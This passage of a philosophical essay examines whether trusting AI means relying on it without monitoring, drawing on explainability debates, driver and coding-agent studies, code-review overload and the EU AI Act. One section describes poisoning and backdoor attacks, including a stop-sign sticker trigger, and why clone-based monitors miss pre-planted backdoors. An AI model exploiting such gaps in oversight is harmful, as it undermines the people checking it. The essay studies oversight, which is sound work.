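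This is a problem for the causal definition of warrant. Suppose the manager reads no invoices and hears nothing from customers. Her trust wouldn't change if a much worse clerk took over, so by Jacovi and Miller's test it seems unwarranted, even if she stopped checking only after reading thousands of nearly perfect invoices. The anti-monitoring account treats reliance with no checking as the clearest case of trust, but someone who doesn't check may lose the sensitivity to change that would make her trust warranted.

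One response is that a trustor's belief needs to respond to the trustee only while she is forming it. On this view, the manager's trust was warranted when she stopped reading, and it remains so because the old clerk's good work caused it. This fits the wording of some definitions, but it would also allow her to trust the new clerk because of the old clerk's record, as long as she didn't know about the replacement. It seems better to require that she would find out about a serious change in reasonable time.

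Someone who relies on a system can learn of its errors without checking for them, for example if customers complain about wrong invoices. A missed cancer may go unnoticed for years, so a physician who stops checking scans needs some other source of information. Han and colleagues suggest making a system's activities transparent to users or to expert auditors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly includes institutional practices that let people audit and correct a system over time among computational reliabilism's indicators. A physician could then stop checking for herself and still know how the system performs, as long as the auditors do their work and tell her what they find.

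She must also be willing to listen when others raise doubts. On Keren's account, trust gives her a reason not to act on certain doubts, and these may include a colleague's remark that the program has seemed odd lately. Strong evidence could still undermine her trust, but if the program changes gradually, the early evidence will be a few such remarks, each easy to dismiss. The vigilant user in *Caveat Usor* is better placed, but only if she can see signs that something is wrong. If the program gives a physician only a daily list of patients to call back, she won't see the scans of the patients it has wrongly left off.

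## What the account says about trusting AI

Suppose a radiologist acts on an AI system's readings without rechecking the scans. On the anti-monitoring account, she trusts the system, whether or not she thinks it has a mind or goodwill. A colleague who rereads every scan trusts it less. The account avoids the argument that people can only rely on AI, not trust it, and it allows that someone can trust a program too little. Accounts that restrict trust to agents make it hard to speak of distrusting software. The debate has largely overlooked this problem, according to *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023).

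### Can software share a goal?

Loi and colleagues intend their theory to cover artificial agents as well as people. But their definition of reliance requires the trustor and the trustee to share a goal. This requirement lets them avoid saying that Kant's neighbours trusted him. It is unclear what it means for software to share a goal.

Taddeo's trading programs come closest to sharing a goal. They act on their own to reach goals, and a buying program and a selling program can both aim to complete a sale. A program that labels X-rays has no such goal, because it only computes a label from an image. If we credit it with the goal its developers built it for, presumably the same correct diagnosis the doctor wants, then the doctor really shares her goal with the developers, and someone like Ryan would say that she trusts them rather than the program.

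Borrowed goals also cause trouble when the developers want something different from what the user wants. Suppose a film service builds its recommendation program to keep people watching for as long as possible. A customer who wants a good film watches whatever the program suggests and never reads a review. Under the definition, she doesn't trust the program, because its goal isn't hers. Critics of such programs may welcome this result, but the customer couldn't discover it by examining her own behaviour or state of mind.

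Ferrario drops the requirement in his 2025 paper. He uses Goldberg's definition of reliance, under which only the trustor needs a goal, and holds that all reliance involves some degree of trust. This clearly covers software, but it also covers microwaves and tides, and it implies that Kant's neighbours, who presumably never checked on him, trusted him a great deal. Ferrario can therefore apply the account to AI without having to explain shared goals, but he can no longer use the answer that Loi and colleagues gave to Baier's example.

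### Delegating without trust in cybersecurity

Even if people can trust AI, doing so may be a bad idea. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, argue against trusting the programs that defend computer networks by detecting unusual activity, coping with faulty data and responding to attacks. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the trustee does it, and reliance as delegating with some control, including the power to stop the program. In the terms used so far, they advise relying on these programs but monitoring them closely.

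Their main reason is that attackers can take over a defending program by interfering with what it learns. In one study they cite, adding 8 per cent false data to a drug-dosing system could change the doses of half the patients by about 75 per cent. In another, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden association that changes a system's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. They put a special sticker on some stop signs, added pictures of these to the training images and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The system then read any stop sign with that sticker as a speed-limit sign, so a self-driving car using it would have driven straight across the junction.

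A system with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, so a good record doesn't show that it is safe. The office manager can learn a lot from 150 correct invoices because tomorrow's invoices will be much like today's, but an attacker picks an input that the checks have missed. Developers can't test every input. For example, tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a system misclassify it, and there are too many possible changes to try.

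In Taddeo's 2010 model, programs could trust each other based on their records. Here she and her co-authors reject that basis. They conclude that nobody can assess these systems' trustworthiness well enough to warrant trusting them.

Taddeo and colleagues still want organisations to use AI for defence where it works well. They object to standards and certificates designed to win users' trust, an aim they find in both American and European policy. They define trust as excluding monitoring, so if a certificate led users to trust a system, those users would lose the protection they need from monitoring it.

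They recommend that suppliers develop the models and manage the training data in house, since many attacks come through outside services. Suppliers should also train each system against another AI that attacks it. Once the system is in use, suppliers should monitor it continuously by comparing it with a clone, a copy running in a controlled environment. Regular mock attacks on the clone establish how the system ought to behave, and an alert goes off if the deployed system diverges from that behavior by more than a set amount.

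The clone should help catch a system that has changed since deployment, for instance by learning from data that an attacker supplied. It is less clear how the clone would catch a backdoor planted before the supplier copied the system, because it would have the same backdoor and would misbehave in the same way if both received the trigger. Protection against such attacks depends mostly on in-house development, and therefore on trusting the people who do it.

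These measures may cost too much for ordinary businesses. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that small firms might adopt only some of them, while national security systems need them all. A firm that can't afford a clone then monitors its software less than a defence ministry does, but it doesn't necessarily trust the software more in Keren's sense, since it might well run a clone if it had the money. In a later chapter, *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Taddeo also considers how to rely on AI that is useful but that nobody is justified in trusting.

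### Bob and the X-rays

Ferrario's advice is more encouraging, though he also sees trust as opposed to monitoring. He begins by saying that people who rely on AI expect their reliance to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

His example is Bob, a lung specialist at a busy hospital who uses an AI system to help him decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob's reliance on the system begins when he asks for a prediction and ends when he accepts or rejects it. His reliance is appropriate if he accepts correct predictions and follows his own judgement when the system is wrong. If he accepts wrong predictions, he is overrelying. Bob usually can't tell at the time whether his reliance is appropriate, because he wouldn't need the system if he knew the right answer. Researchers can check afterwards by comparing his decisions with confirmed diagnoses.

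Bob relies on the system appropriately, but only with enormous effort. He repeatedly checks its documentation against the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him an interface showing technical details such as the system's retraining schedule. The other specialists use the same system just as appropriately with far less trouble. When they tease him, he replies that "you can never be too sure". Ferrario concludes that Bob's reliance is appropriate but inefficient, and that this inefficiency is related to what people commonly call a lack of trust. On his account, trust is a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is.

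Ferrario calls reliance calibrated if the system's real capabilities cause it. Bob accepts a prediction about a difficult image only because the engineer's interface has given him an accurate idea of how well the system performs. This notion of calibration is closer to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust than to a match between levels of trust and performance.

Later, Bob understands the system well enough to need fewer checks, but hospital policy requires him to carry out a series of checks and record the reasons for his treatment decisions. Ferrario says that Bob's trust can still grow, because it depends on his confidence as well as his monitoring. This follows from the second axiom of the 2023 model.

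But the model limits how far his trust can grow. If a correct diagnosis is worth $1,000 to Bob and the required checks take $100 worth of his time, his level of trust can't exceed 0.91 with q = 2, even if he is certain the system is right. Ferrario could remove the limit by counting only the checks Bob would choose to make, but researchers couldn't measure those by timing him.

### Is more trust more efficient?

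If two doctors reach the same diagnoses with the same system, the one who spends less time checking is more efficient. Here, greater trust means greater efficiency almost by definition, but it may not when checking improves the result.

Suppose an AI system drafts letters to patients, and 5 per cent of the drafts contain an error that costs the hospital $500. The doctor can't edit the letters herself, and the early version of the system ignores her corrections. She gains nothing by reading the drafts, so she sends them as they are, and errors cost $25 per letter on average. A new version makes as many errors but fixes any that she points out. Reading a draft takes $12 worth of her time and catches 80 per cent of errors, which reduces their average cost to $5. Including her time, each letter now costs $17 instead of $25.

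Her reliance has become more efficient because she monitors more. Yet under the 2023 formula, she trusts the better version less than the early one, which she trusted fully. The early version is like the assistant who ignored every correction, and such cases are a problem for anyone who treats trust as efficiency.

Ferrario could answer that the doctor's reliance on the early version wasn't appropriate, since she sent out letters with errors. That is true, but it means she has to know how much checking appropriate reliance requires before she can tell whether checking less would be more efficient. With the new version, she should read every draft, and if she trusted it enough to skip the reading, she would cost the hospital money.

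The hospital's rules create a gap in the other direction. Bob's trust grows as he becomes more confident, but the required checks take as long as before, and his diagnoses may be no better. Ferrario describes confidence as a measure of "informational efficiency", which seems to stretch the word "efficiency".

He acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested the quantitative model and suggests that in the study of AI, trust may eventually have to "pass the torch to reliance". Researchers can already record how often users accept correct predictions and how long they spend on each one. They can also change the system's capabilities and see whether users respond. It isn't obvious what a separate figure for trust would add to these measurements.

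### Why explanations rarely build a user's trust

Ferrario also proposes an experiment with Bob and his colleagues. Researchers would compare a standard AI system with one that also explains its predictions in ordinary language, and track how the doctors' reliance and trust changed with repeated use. He acknowledges that the explanations might lower trust at first, because the doctors would spend time exploring them. This goes against a common assumption in research on explainable AI, which develops ways to help people understand how a system works or why it gave a particular answer. One method highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

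Many studies assume that such explanations increase trust, but according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), the experimental results are mixed. One possible reason is that explanations can reveal faults that users would otherwise miss.

In 2022, Ferrario and Loi asked what it would mean for explanations to foster trust in AI. On their view, explanations do so only if they justify a user's belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads the user to monitor the system less. They doubt that explanations meet either condition.

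A doctor can learn from an explanation why the system gave a certain answer, but not how often its answers are right. Hospitals can find that out in other ways, such as by testing the system on many cases with known diagnoses. Ferrario and Loi argue that it would be a mistake to consider an explainable system tested only a few times more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

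Reading explanations is also a form of monitoring. A doctor might look at the highlighted parts of a scan to decide whether to accept an AI system's prediction. On the anti-monitoring account, the more she does this, the less she trusts the system. Even with an explanation, she may still need to discuss the prediction with colleagues or ask about biases in the training data.

Ferrario and Loi accept that some doctors may see a convincing explanation and stop checking the AI. But if the explanation doesn't justify checking less, neither the doctors' belief nor their reduced checking amounts to justified and warranted trust.

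Jacovi and colleagues see more ways for explanations to help, by making the system itself more trustworthy, increasing trust in a system that deserves it, or increasing distrust in one that doesn't. Ferrario and Loi reply that helping a user spot errors improves the user's decisions but doesn't change the algorithm's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues could include explainability in the "contract" that the system has to keep, but then explanations would contribute to trustworthiness only because the contract requires them.

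Other writers have also questioned the link between transparency and trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports the argument that people who ask for transparency are asking for more control, and that control reduces their need for trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that people may need trust because explanation is difficult. For example, a doctor who can't follow an explanation still has to decide whether to use an AI's prediction.

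An earlier version of Ferrario and Loi's paper was slightly more hopeful. It allowed that explanations justify trust in a limited number of dealings between physicians and AI, according to a summary by Pedeferri (2021) in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*. The earlier version emphasised practical obstacles, such as the shortcomings of existing explanation methods. Better methods might overcome those, but they wouldn't answer the later argument that using an explanation is itself monitoring.

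### Explanations that come before trust

One objection is that monitoring at one time might still justify trust at another. A doctor could read the explanations for 200 predictions, find them sensible, and then stop reading them. Ferrario and Loi reply that past monitoring can't increase the trust she had while she was doing it. They say explanations can increase her later trust only if they have helped developers fix faults and other tests have then shown that the system has become more reliable.

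The reply is right about the period when she was reading the explanations, but it seems too strict about the later one. She learned something from 200 sensible explanations, even if a large trial would have taught her more. Ferrario's own 2025 view is less strict. He says that consulting the engineer's interface lowers Bob's trust at the time, but that what Bob learns from it may later justify relying on the system with little or no monitoring. The interface gives technical information about the system instead of explaining individual predictions, but the same reasoning seems to apply to explanations.

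A patient also seems to have good reason to trust an AI system if she hears that developers used explanations to test and improve it before her hospital adopted it. Ferrario and Loi answer that explanations may make faults easier to find but aren't necessary for assessing reliability, since test results are enough.

How much explanations add depends on which tests have been run. Suppose the doctors at a clinic circle suspicious moles in ink, and developers use the clinic's photographs both to train and to test a program that detects skin cancer. The program could score well just by detecting ink. More tests with similar photographs wouldn't expose the fault, but an explanation that highlighted the ink might do so at once. Photographs from other clinics would also expose it, so Ferrario and Loi are right that explanations aren't necessary. But until someone has run those tests, explanations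 are evidence of the program's reliability and can give people a reason to trust it more or less.

Philosophers have also debated whether anyone should trust a system that nobody can explain. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that people can appropriately trust such a system if they have sound inductive grounds, which presumably include a good record. Fan (2025) replied that such systems are unsuitable for trust because they are opaque, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Ferrario and Loi's emphasis on testing puts them closer to Baron. But the argument about cybersecurity suggests a limit to Baron's position, because a good record is weak evidence about a system that attackers may already have altered.

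### Trusting a doctor who uses AI

Ferrario and Loi think explanations can support a different kind of trust, which is trust in an AI system and its user together. They call this pair an AI-user dyad. For example, a patient usually gets her diagnosis from a doctor who has consulted an AI system, not from the system itself. Here the patient is the trustor, and the doctor, who was the trustor in the earlier cases, is part of what she trusts.

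The main example is an experienced dermatologist who uses an AI system that classifies pictures of skin lesions as cancer or not cancer. When he and the system disagree about one patient, he is tempted to ignore it, but he hesitates because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then uses an explanation method that highlights the parts of the picture that contributed most to the prediction. Those parts are far from the lesion and very unlikely to have anything to do with whether it is cancer, so he goes with his own diagnosis.

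The dermatologist's close monitoring has not made the system more accurate, but he has probably avoided a mistake. If explanations regularly help him in this way, the dyad of doctor and system is more reliable than the system alone, and his patients have a reason to trust the dyad. They might, for example, stop asking other doctors for a second opinion.

Whether explanations help the physician depends on how he uses them. Suppose the system is right about 90 of every 100 pictures. If the explanations lead him to correct four of its ten errors and wrongly overrule it once, he and the system together are right about 93. If he wrongly overrules it six times, they are right about only 88, and his patients would have been better off with the system alone. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, whom Ferrario and Loi cite, doubts that physicians can detect an AI's errors. An explanation also may not accurately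 represent how the system works, and even when the system highlights the lesion itself, it might still be wrong about it.

Ferrario and Loi use the dyad to explain the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely. If the dermatologist trusted the system fully, he would accept all of its mistakes. His checking lets his patients check less. This isn't a contradiction, because he is deciding how far to trust the system, while they are deciding how far to trust it when he uses it. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) similarly recommends making the whole social and technical setting of an AI system trustworthy, not only the system.

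The patient still needs grounds for her trust. Test data on a particular pair of doctor and AI system is harder to collect than data on the system alone, and patients are unlikely to see any, partly because poor results would embarrass the doctor and the hospital. Ferrario and Loi therefore treat explainability as a proxy for the pair's reliability. If that is reasonable, explanations could also serve as a proxy for the reliability of a new AI system that few people have tested. This again suggests that Ferrario and Loi were too strict about the user's own trust.

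A hospital's use of explainable AI is a rather weak proxy for how carefully its doctors use AI. A patient who hears about it will feel equally reassured whether her own doctor studies the explanations or ignores them. Her trust may be justified, but it isn't warranted, because it wouldn't change if her doctor became careless. Ferrario and Loi recognise that public trust might be justified without being warranted, and suggest that new institutions could audit AI systems together with their users. They leave open whether such controls are compatible with high public trust. If only the trustor's own monitoring counts, as in the 2023 model, the auditors' work needn't reduce the patient's trust.

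The arrangement also requires the doctor to keep questioning the system. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* presents this as a problem that Ferrario and Loi's argument leaves open, since they asked when explanations lead to trust, not whether explanations remain useful once people trust the system. Explanations improve decisions only if users examine them critically, but trust, as Nguyen describes it, means putting such questions out of mind. A doctor who helped develop a system may find it especially easy to stop questioning it, because she thinks it suits her needs. The explanations could still help investigators work out what went wrong after a patient was harmed, but they would no longer prevent the harm.

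*Attitudinal Tensions* suggests, as one remedy, leaving trust to some people and deliberation to others. The AI-user dyad does this by having the patient trust and the doctor deliberate.

The case for such a division weakens as AI systems improve. If a system were right about 99 of every 100 pictures, the dermatologist could correct at most one error, and wrongly overruling the system once would cancel the benefit. His patients might then do better with a doctor who accepted the system's predictions, unless he could find the one error without rejecting any correct predictions. Their trust would depend mainly on the system's test results, and explanations would matter much less.

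## How people monitor AI systems in practice

If trust is reliance with little monitoring, people who say they trust a system more should check it less. If they didn't, a defender of the account could still keep the definition by saying that people are bad at reporting their own trust. But the account gets much of its appeal from everyday judgements, such as that a client who double-checks all of an accountant's calculations doesn't trust the accountant. That appeal would be hard to explain if people's reports of trust had nothing to do with how much they checked.

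### Drivers' glances

Researchers tested the prediction on automated cars before chatbots were common. Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, put 35 people in a driving simulator in which the car drove itself, and gave them a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to check on the automation, and they reported how much they trusted it.

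Drivers who reported more trust looked up less often. Drivers also tended to check less as their trust grew during the session. The anti-monitoring account predicts both results. Hergeth and colleagues suggested that a car might eventually infer its driver's trust from where the driver looks.

That inference works only if little besides trust affects how often people look up. Giving everyone a side task helps, but drivers who found it harder may have looked up less without trusting the car more. People may also check less in a simulator than on a road, because a simulated crash can't hurt them. The sample of 35 people is also small. If a study of this size found a correlation of −0.4 between trust and checking, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to −0.08.

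Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that a busy person may check a machine too little, whatever they think of it. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

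### What people say and what they do

Later research on AI has found that people's reported trust often doesn't match their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people said they trusted a system but didn't use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or thought it too risky. It also describes the opposite pattern in a cross-cultural study, where people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

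Most of these studies measured something other than checking, so they may not count against the prediction as much as they seem to. According to Everett and colleagues, researchers usually measure trusting behaviour by whether people rely on a system, delegate a task to it or change their judgement after its advice. Suppose one doctor accepts a program's diagnosis at once, and another accepts it after examining the scan for twenty minutes. Both doctors get the same score on these measures because both followed the advice. On the anti-monitoring account, the second doctor trusts the program much less.

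The questions about trust vary too. Some researchers ask "Do you trust ChatGPT?", while others ask a series of questions, including whether ChatGPT is reliable, which mixes trust with an opinion about the system's abilities. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. A user might give a chatbot a low score for sincerity and still paste its spreadsheet formulas into her accounts without reading them, because she trusts its arithmetic.

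*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a 2024 review that Ferrario wrote with Benk and two others, found a similar lack of agreement. According to Ferrario's later summary, researchers had measured trust using single questions, questionnaires made up for one study, and observations of behaviour. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether, say, explanations increase trust, even if their observations were consistent with each other.

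Even a perfect negative correlation between reported trust and checking wouldn't show whether trust is the absence of checking or causes people to check less. Keren thinks trust gives people a reason not to check, so he would also expect people who trust more to check less. The correlation would be evidence against the view that trust and checking are unrelated.

### From approving to interrupting

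Coding agents provide much more detailed records of monitoring. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software, runs commands and works through many steps on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. In early 2026, its default setting required users to approve each action before the agent took it, but they could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

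In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with around 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

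Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, gives less weight to the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but more than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption.

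Whether the experienced users monitor less depends on how long they spend watching the agent, which the records don't show. Suppose a new user works through 100 turns, each with six approval requests, and spends five seconds on each request. That takes 50 minutes. She also interrupts the agent five times, for two minutes each, which brings her monitoring time to an hour. Over the same number of turns, an experienced user handles no approval requests and interrupts nine times, which takes 18 minutes. If she also watches the agent for about 25 seconds per turn, she too spends about an hour monitoring. If she doesn't watch it, she spends only the 18 minutes.

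The 2023 model considers only the effort that monitoring takes. If the two users planned the same hour of monitoring and everything else is equal, they have the same level of trust, and the experienced user who makes coffee has more. The model leaves out Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between preventing mistakes and limiting the damage afterwards. Approving each step is meant to prevent mistakes. An interruption often comes after a mistake, so the user has to believe that she'll notice it and can still undo the damage. Her opinion of the agent may not have improved since her first week, and she may only have learned that most bad edits are easy to reverse.

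Interruptions are also a rough measure of monitoring, because people interrupt for many reasons, not only to guard against the agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step herself or had changed her mind.

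The number of interventions also depends on how many mistakes there are to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching less closely, or they may have watched just as closely and found less to fix.

The comparison between new and experienced users is also weakened by who reaches 750 sessions. These are the people who kept using the product, and they may have been more willing to let it work on its own from the start. Anthropic also says that some people may have always wanted automatic approval but taken a while to change the default setting. It still says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". That may be right, but the company didn't ask these users how much they trusted the agent,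 and its figures cover only its own products.

Sometimes the agent itself stops the work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. An agent that asks when it is unsure may save the user some checking. Answering its questions takes time, but it doesn't fit the definition of monitoring very well, because the user didn't decide to look into the work. The user also has to rely on the agent to stop when it needs help, and Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

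### Approving without reading

Approving a request takes the user time whether or not she reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported figures that suggest many users approve requests without reading them. Users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans it presented for approval.

Nearly all the requests are probably for harmless commands, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The 97 per cent approval rate therefore doesn't show on its own that users are careless. The comparison with plans doesn't show it either, because people also reject safe plans that aren't what they had in mind. Researchers can only find out whether users read the requests by slipping in one that a careful reader would refuse.

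Anthropic had an outside firm test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. At some point the firm replaced the text of one permission request with the dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

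The company published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The test setting may also have made reviewers look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they had little reason to read carefully. A developer who could lose a week of her own work might do better. But real users do seem to find the approval requests tiresome. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about the kinds of commands that can delete files.

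These testers are a problem for any measure that counts the time or money spent on checking. Someone who clicks "approve" 50 times without reading spends several minutes on it, and if she planned to spend that time, the formula subtracts it from her trust. But monitoring, as Castelfranchi and Falcone define it, involves acting to find something out, and she finds out nothing. Loi and colleagues could reply that such clicks aren't monitoring. Then her monitoring is close to zero and her trust is nearly complete, although someone who timed her would have judged her a fairly careful user.

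The drop from 17 to 5 per cent may have happened because the testers came to trust the agent after dozens of harmless requests, or because they were bored. The drivers in the simulator also checked less as the session went on, but they reported more trust, which is some reason to think that trust was involved. Anthropic doesn't give any reports of trust from the testers.

### More code than people can review

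People also stop checking because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

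The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, developers were proposing about 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the company attributed around 90 per cent of them to AI. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

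The total amount of reviewing increased, though the percentages don't show it. The approximate figures below come from applying the percentages to a team that used to propose 100 changes in a given period.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

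People at this company were doing more checking than ever, but about nine times as many changes went through unchecked. Trust appears to have fallen if we count reviews, but to have risen if we measure how much checking the average change received. The 2023 model favours the second measure because it gives each job its own level of trust. But it seems odd to say that reviewers trusted the code more when they were reviewing twice as much of it and falling behind.

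He and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the reviewers weren't simply more trusting of AI. Within the same month, an author's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as that author's other changes of similar size. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. If reviewers had been skipping AI-written code because they trusted it, one would expect fewer reviews, fewer comments and quicker approval. The fall in reviewing seems to have affected all kinds of changes, which fits a shortage of time better than greater trust in AI.

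The company may still have come to trust its automated reviewers. Late in the period, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which was a policy decision and not just the result of a backlog. The study used records from the company's software and included no questions about trust. An approval without a comment is also ambiguous, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say.

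It is also unclear whether the missing reviews did any harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer. A company that does this based on good evidence about certain kinds of change is closer to trusting those changes than one that lets through whatever its reviewers didn't have time to check.

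The same shortage may be developing in peer review. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a whole reviewing cycle, though the paper doesn't measure this. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. Now that anyone can have clear prose on demand, Kostakos thinks reviewers should mostly ignore it. The writing was a quick way to judge a paper, but AI has made it much less informative, so proper checking takes more time just when there are more papers to check.

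### Trusting and failing to keep up

In these cases, two people can behave in the same way for different reasons. One reviewer approves a change unread because she thinks the agent handles such changes well, and another does so because she has 40 more to get through before she can go home. The second reviewer is like the solicitor in the middle of a trial, who would have read her junior colleague's papers if she had had time.

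Keren's account distinguishes the two reviewers because only the first sees the agent's record as a reason not to check, though he wouldn't apply the word "trust" to software. The compromise that extends paradigmatic trust to software makes the same distinction, and counts only the first reviewer as trusting the agent.

The quantitative model can also separate them in some cases. It measures the monitoring that people plan to do. The overworked reviewer may have planned to read every change and then run out of time. In that case the model counts her trust as low, even though the records show that she read nothing. The model also measures monitoring by its cost. If a busy month makes each minute of her time twice as valuable, and she spends five minutes on a change instead of ten, the cost is the same and so is her level of trust.

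This doesn't work once she knows that she won't have time. If she plans to spend no time checking, the cost is zero however valuable her time is. Under the formula, she then trusts the agent completely, as long as she expects the company to benefit from the change. Dismissing half the reviewers could therefore raise trust by this measure.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in a quiet week. An overworked reviewer should go back to reading changes, while a trusting one should still leave them unread. Researchers with records like those of He and colleagues could check whether each reviewer comments on a larger share of changes when fewer are waiting. The test would be imperfect, because a bored reviewer might read changes she trusts, but it would be better evidence about trust than the monthly total.

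Many companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models, outside Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. It offers two explanations. Nobody can approve every step of a task that has hundreds, and experienced users, who leave agents alone more, may also set them harder tasks. The first explanation concerns capacity and the second may reflect trust, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

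### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

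These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. A system with a stop button can satisfy it even if nobody presses the button. On the anti-monitoring account, an opportunity to check doesn't reduce trust unless the trustor uses it or plans to, so an overseer can have these controls and still trust the system completely.

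The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is clearly monitoring, and it is required however good the system is. Under the formula, the time these people spend checking lowers their trust. But if the account measures what people would choose to do, an officer who thinks the system is excellent and confirms the match only because the law requires it can still trust the system completely.

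The requirement about automation bias concerns the overseer's attitude. It is hard to see how someone with Nguyen's unquestioning attitude could keep in mind that she may be relying on the system too much, since she has stopped asking whether it works. The vigilant user in *Caveat Usor*, who is ready to suspend her trust at signs of a fault, comes closer to what the law requires.

Trust may make compulsory checking worse, even if the two are compatible. An overseer who is sure the system is right has no reason of her own to read the 200th match as carefully as the first. The testers who approved dangerous commands were also carrying out a check someone else had designed, and after 50 requests they caught one in twenty of those commands. A regulator that asked only whether a person had approved each action would have found nothing wrong. It would learn more by planting a few false matches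 and counting how many the overseers caught.

### What a test of the formula would need

In December 2025, Ferrario acknowledged that the quantitative model still lacked systematic testing and needed a fuller account of how people arrive at the probabilities on which the stakes depend. The studies of drivers, testers and code reviewers don't fill these gaps. Hergeth and colleagues recorded trust and glances but used a simulator, where it is hard to say what a driver stood to gain or lose. The coding studies have plenty of data on checking but none on reported trust.

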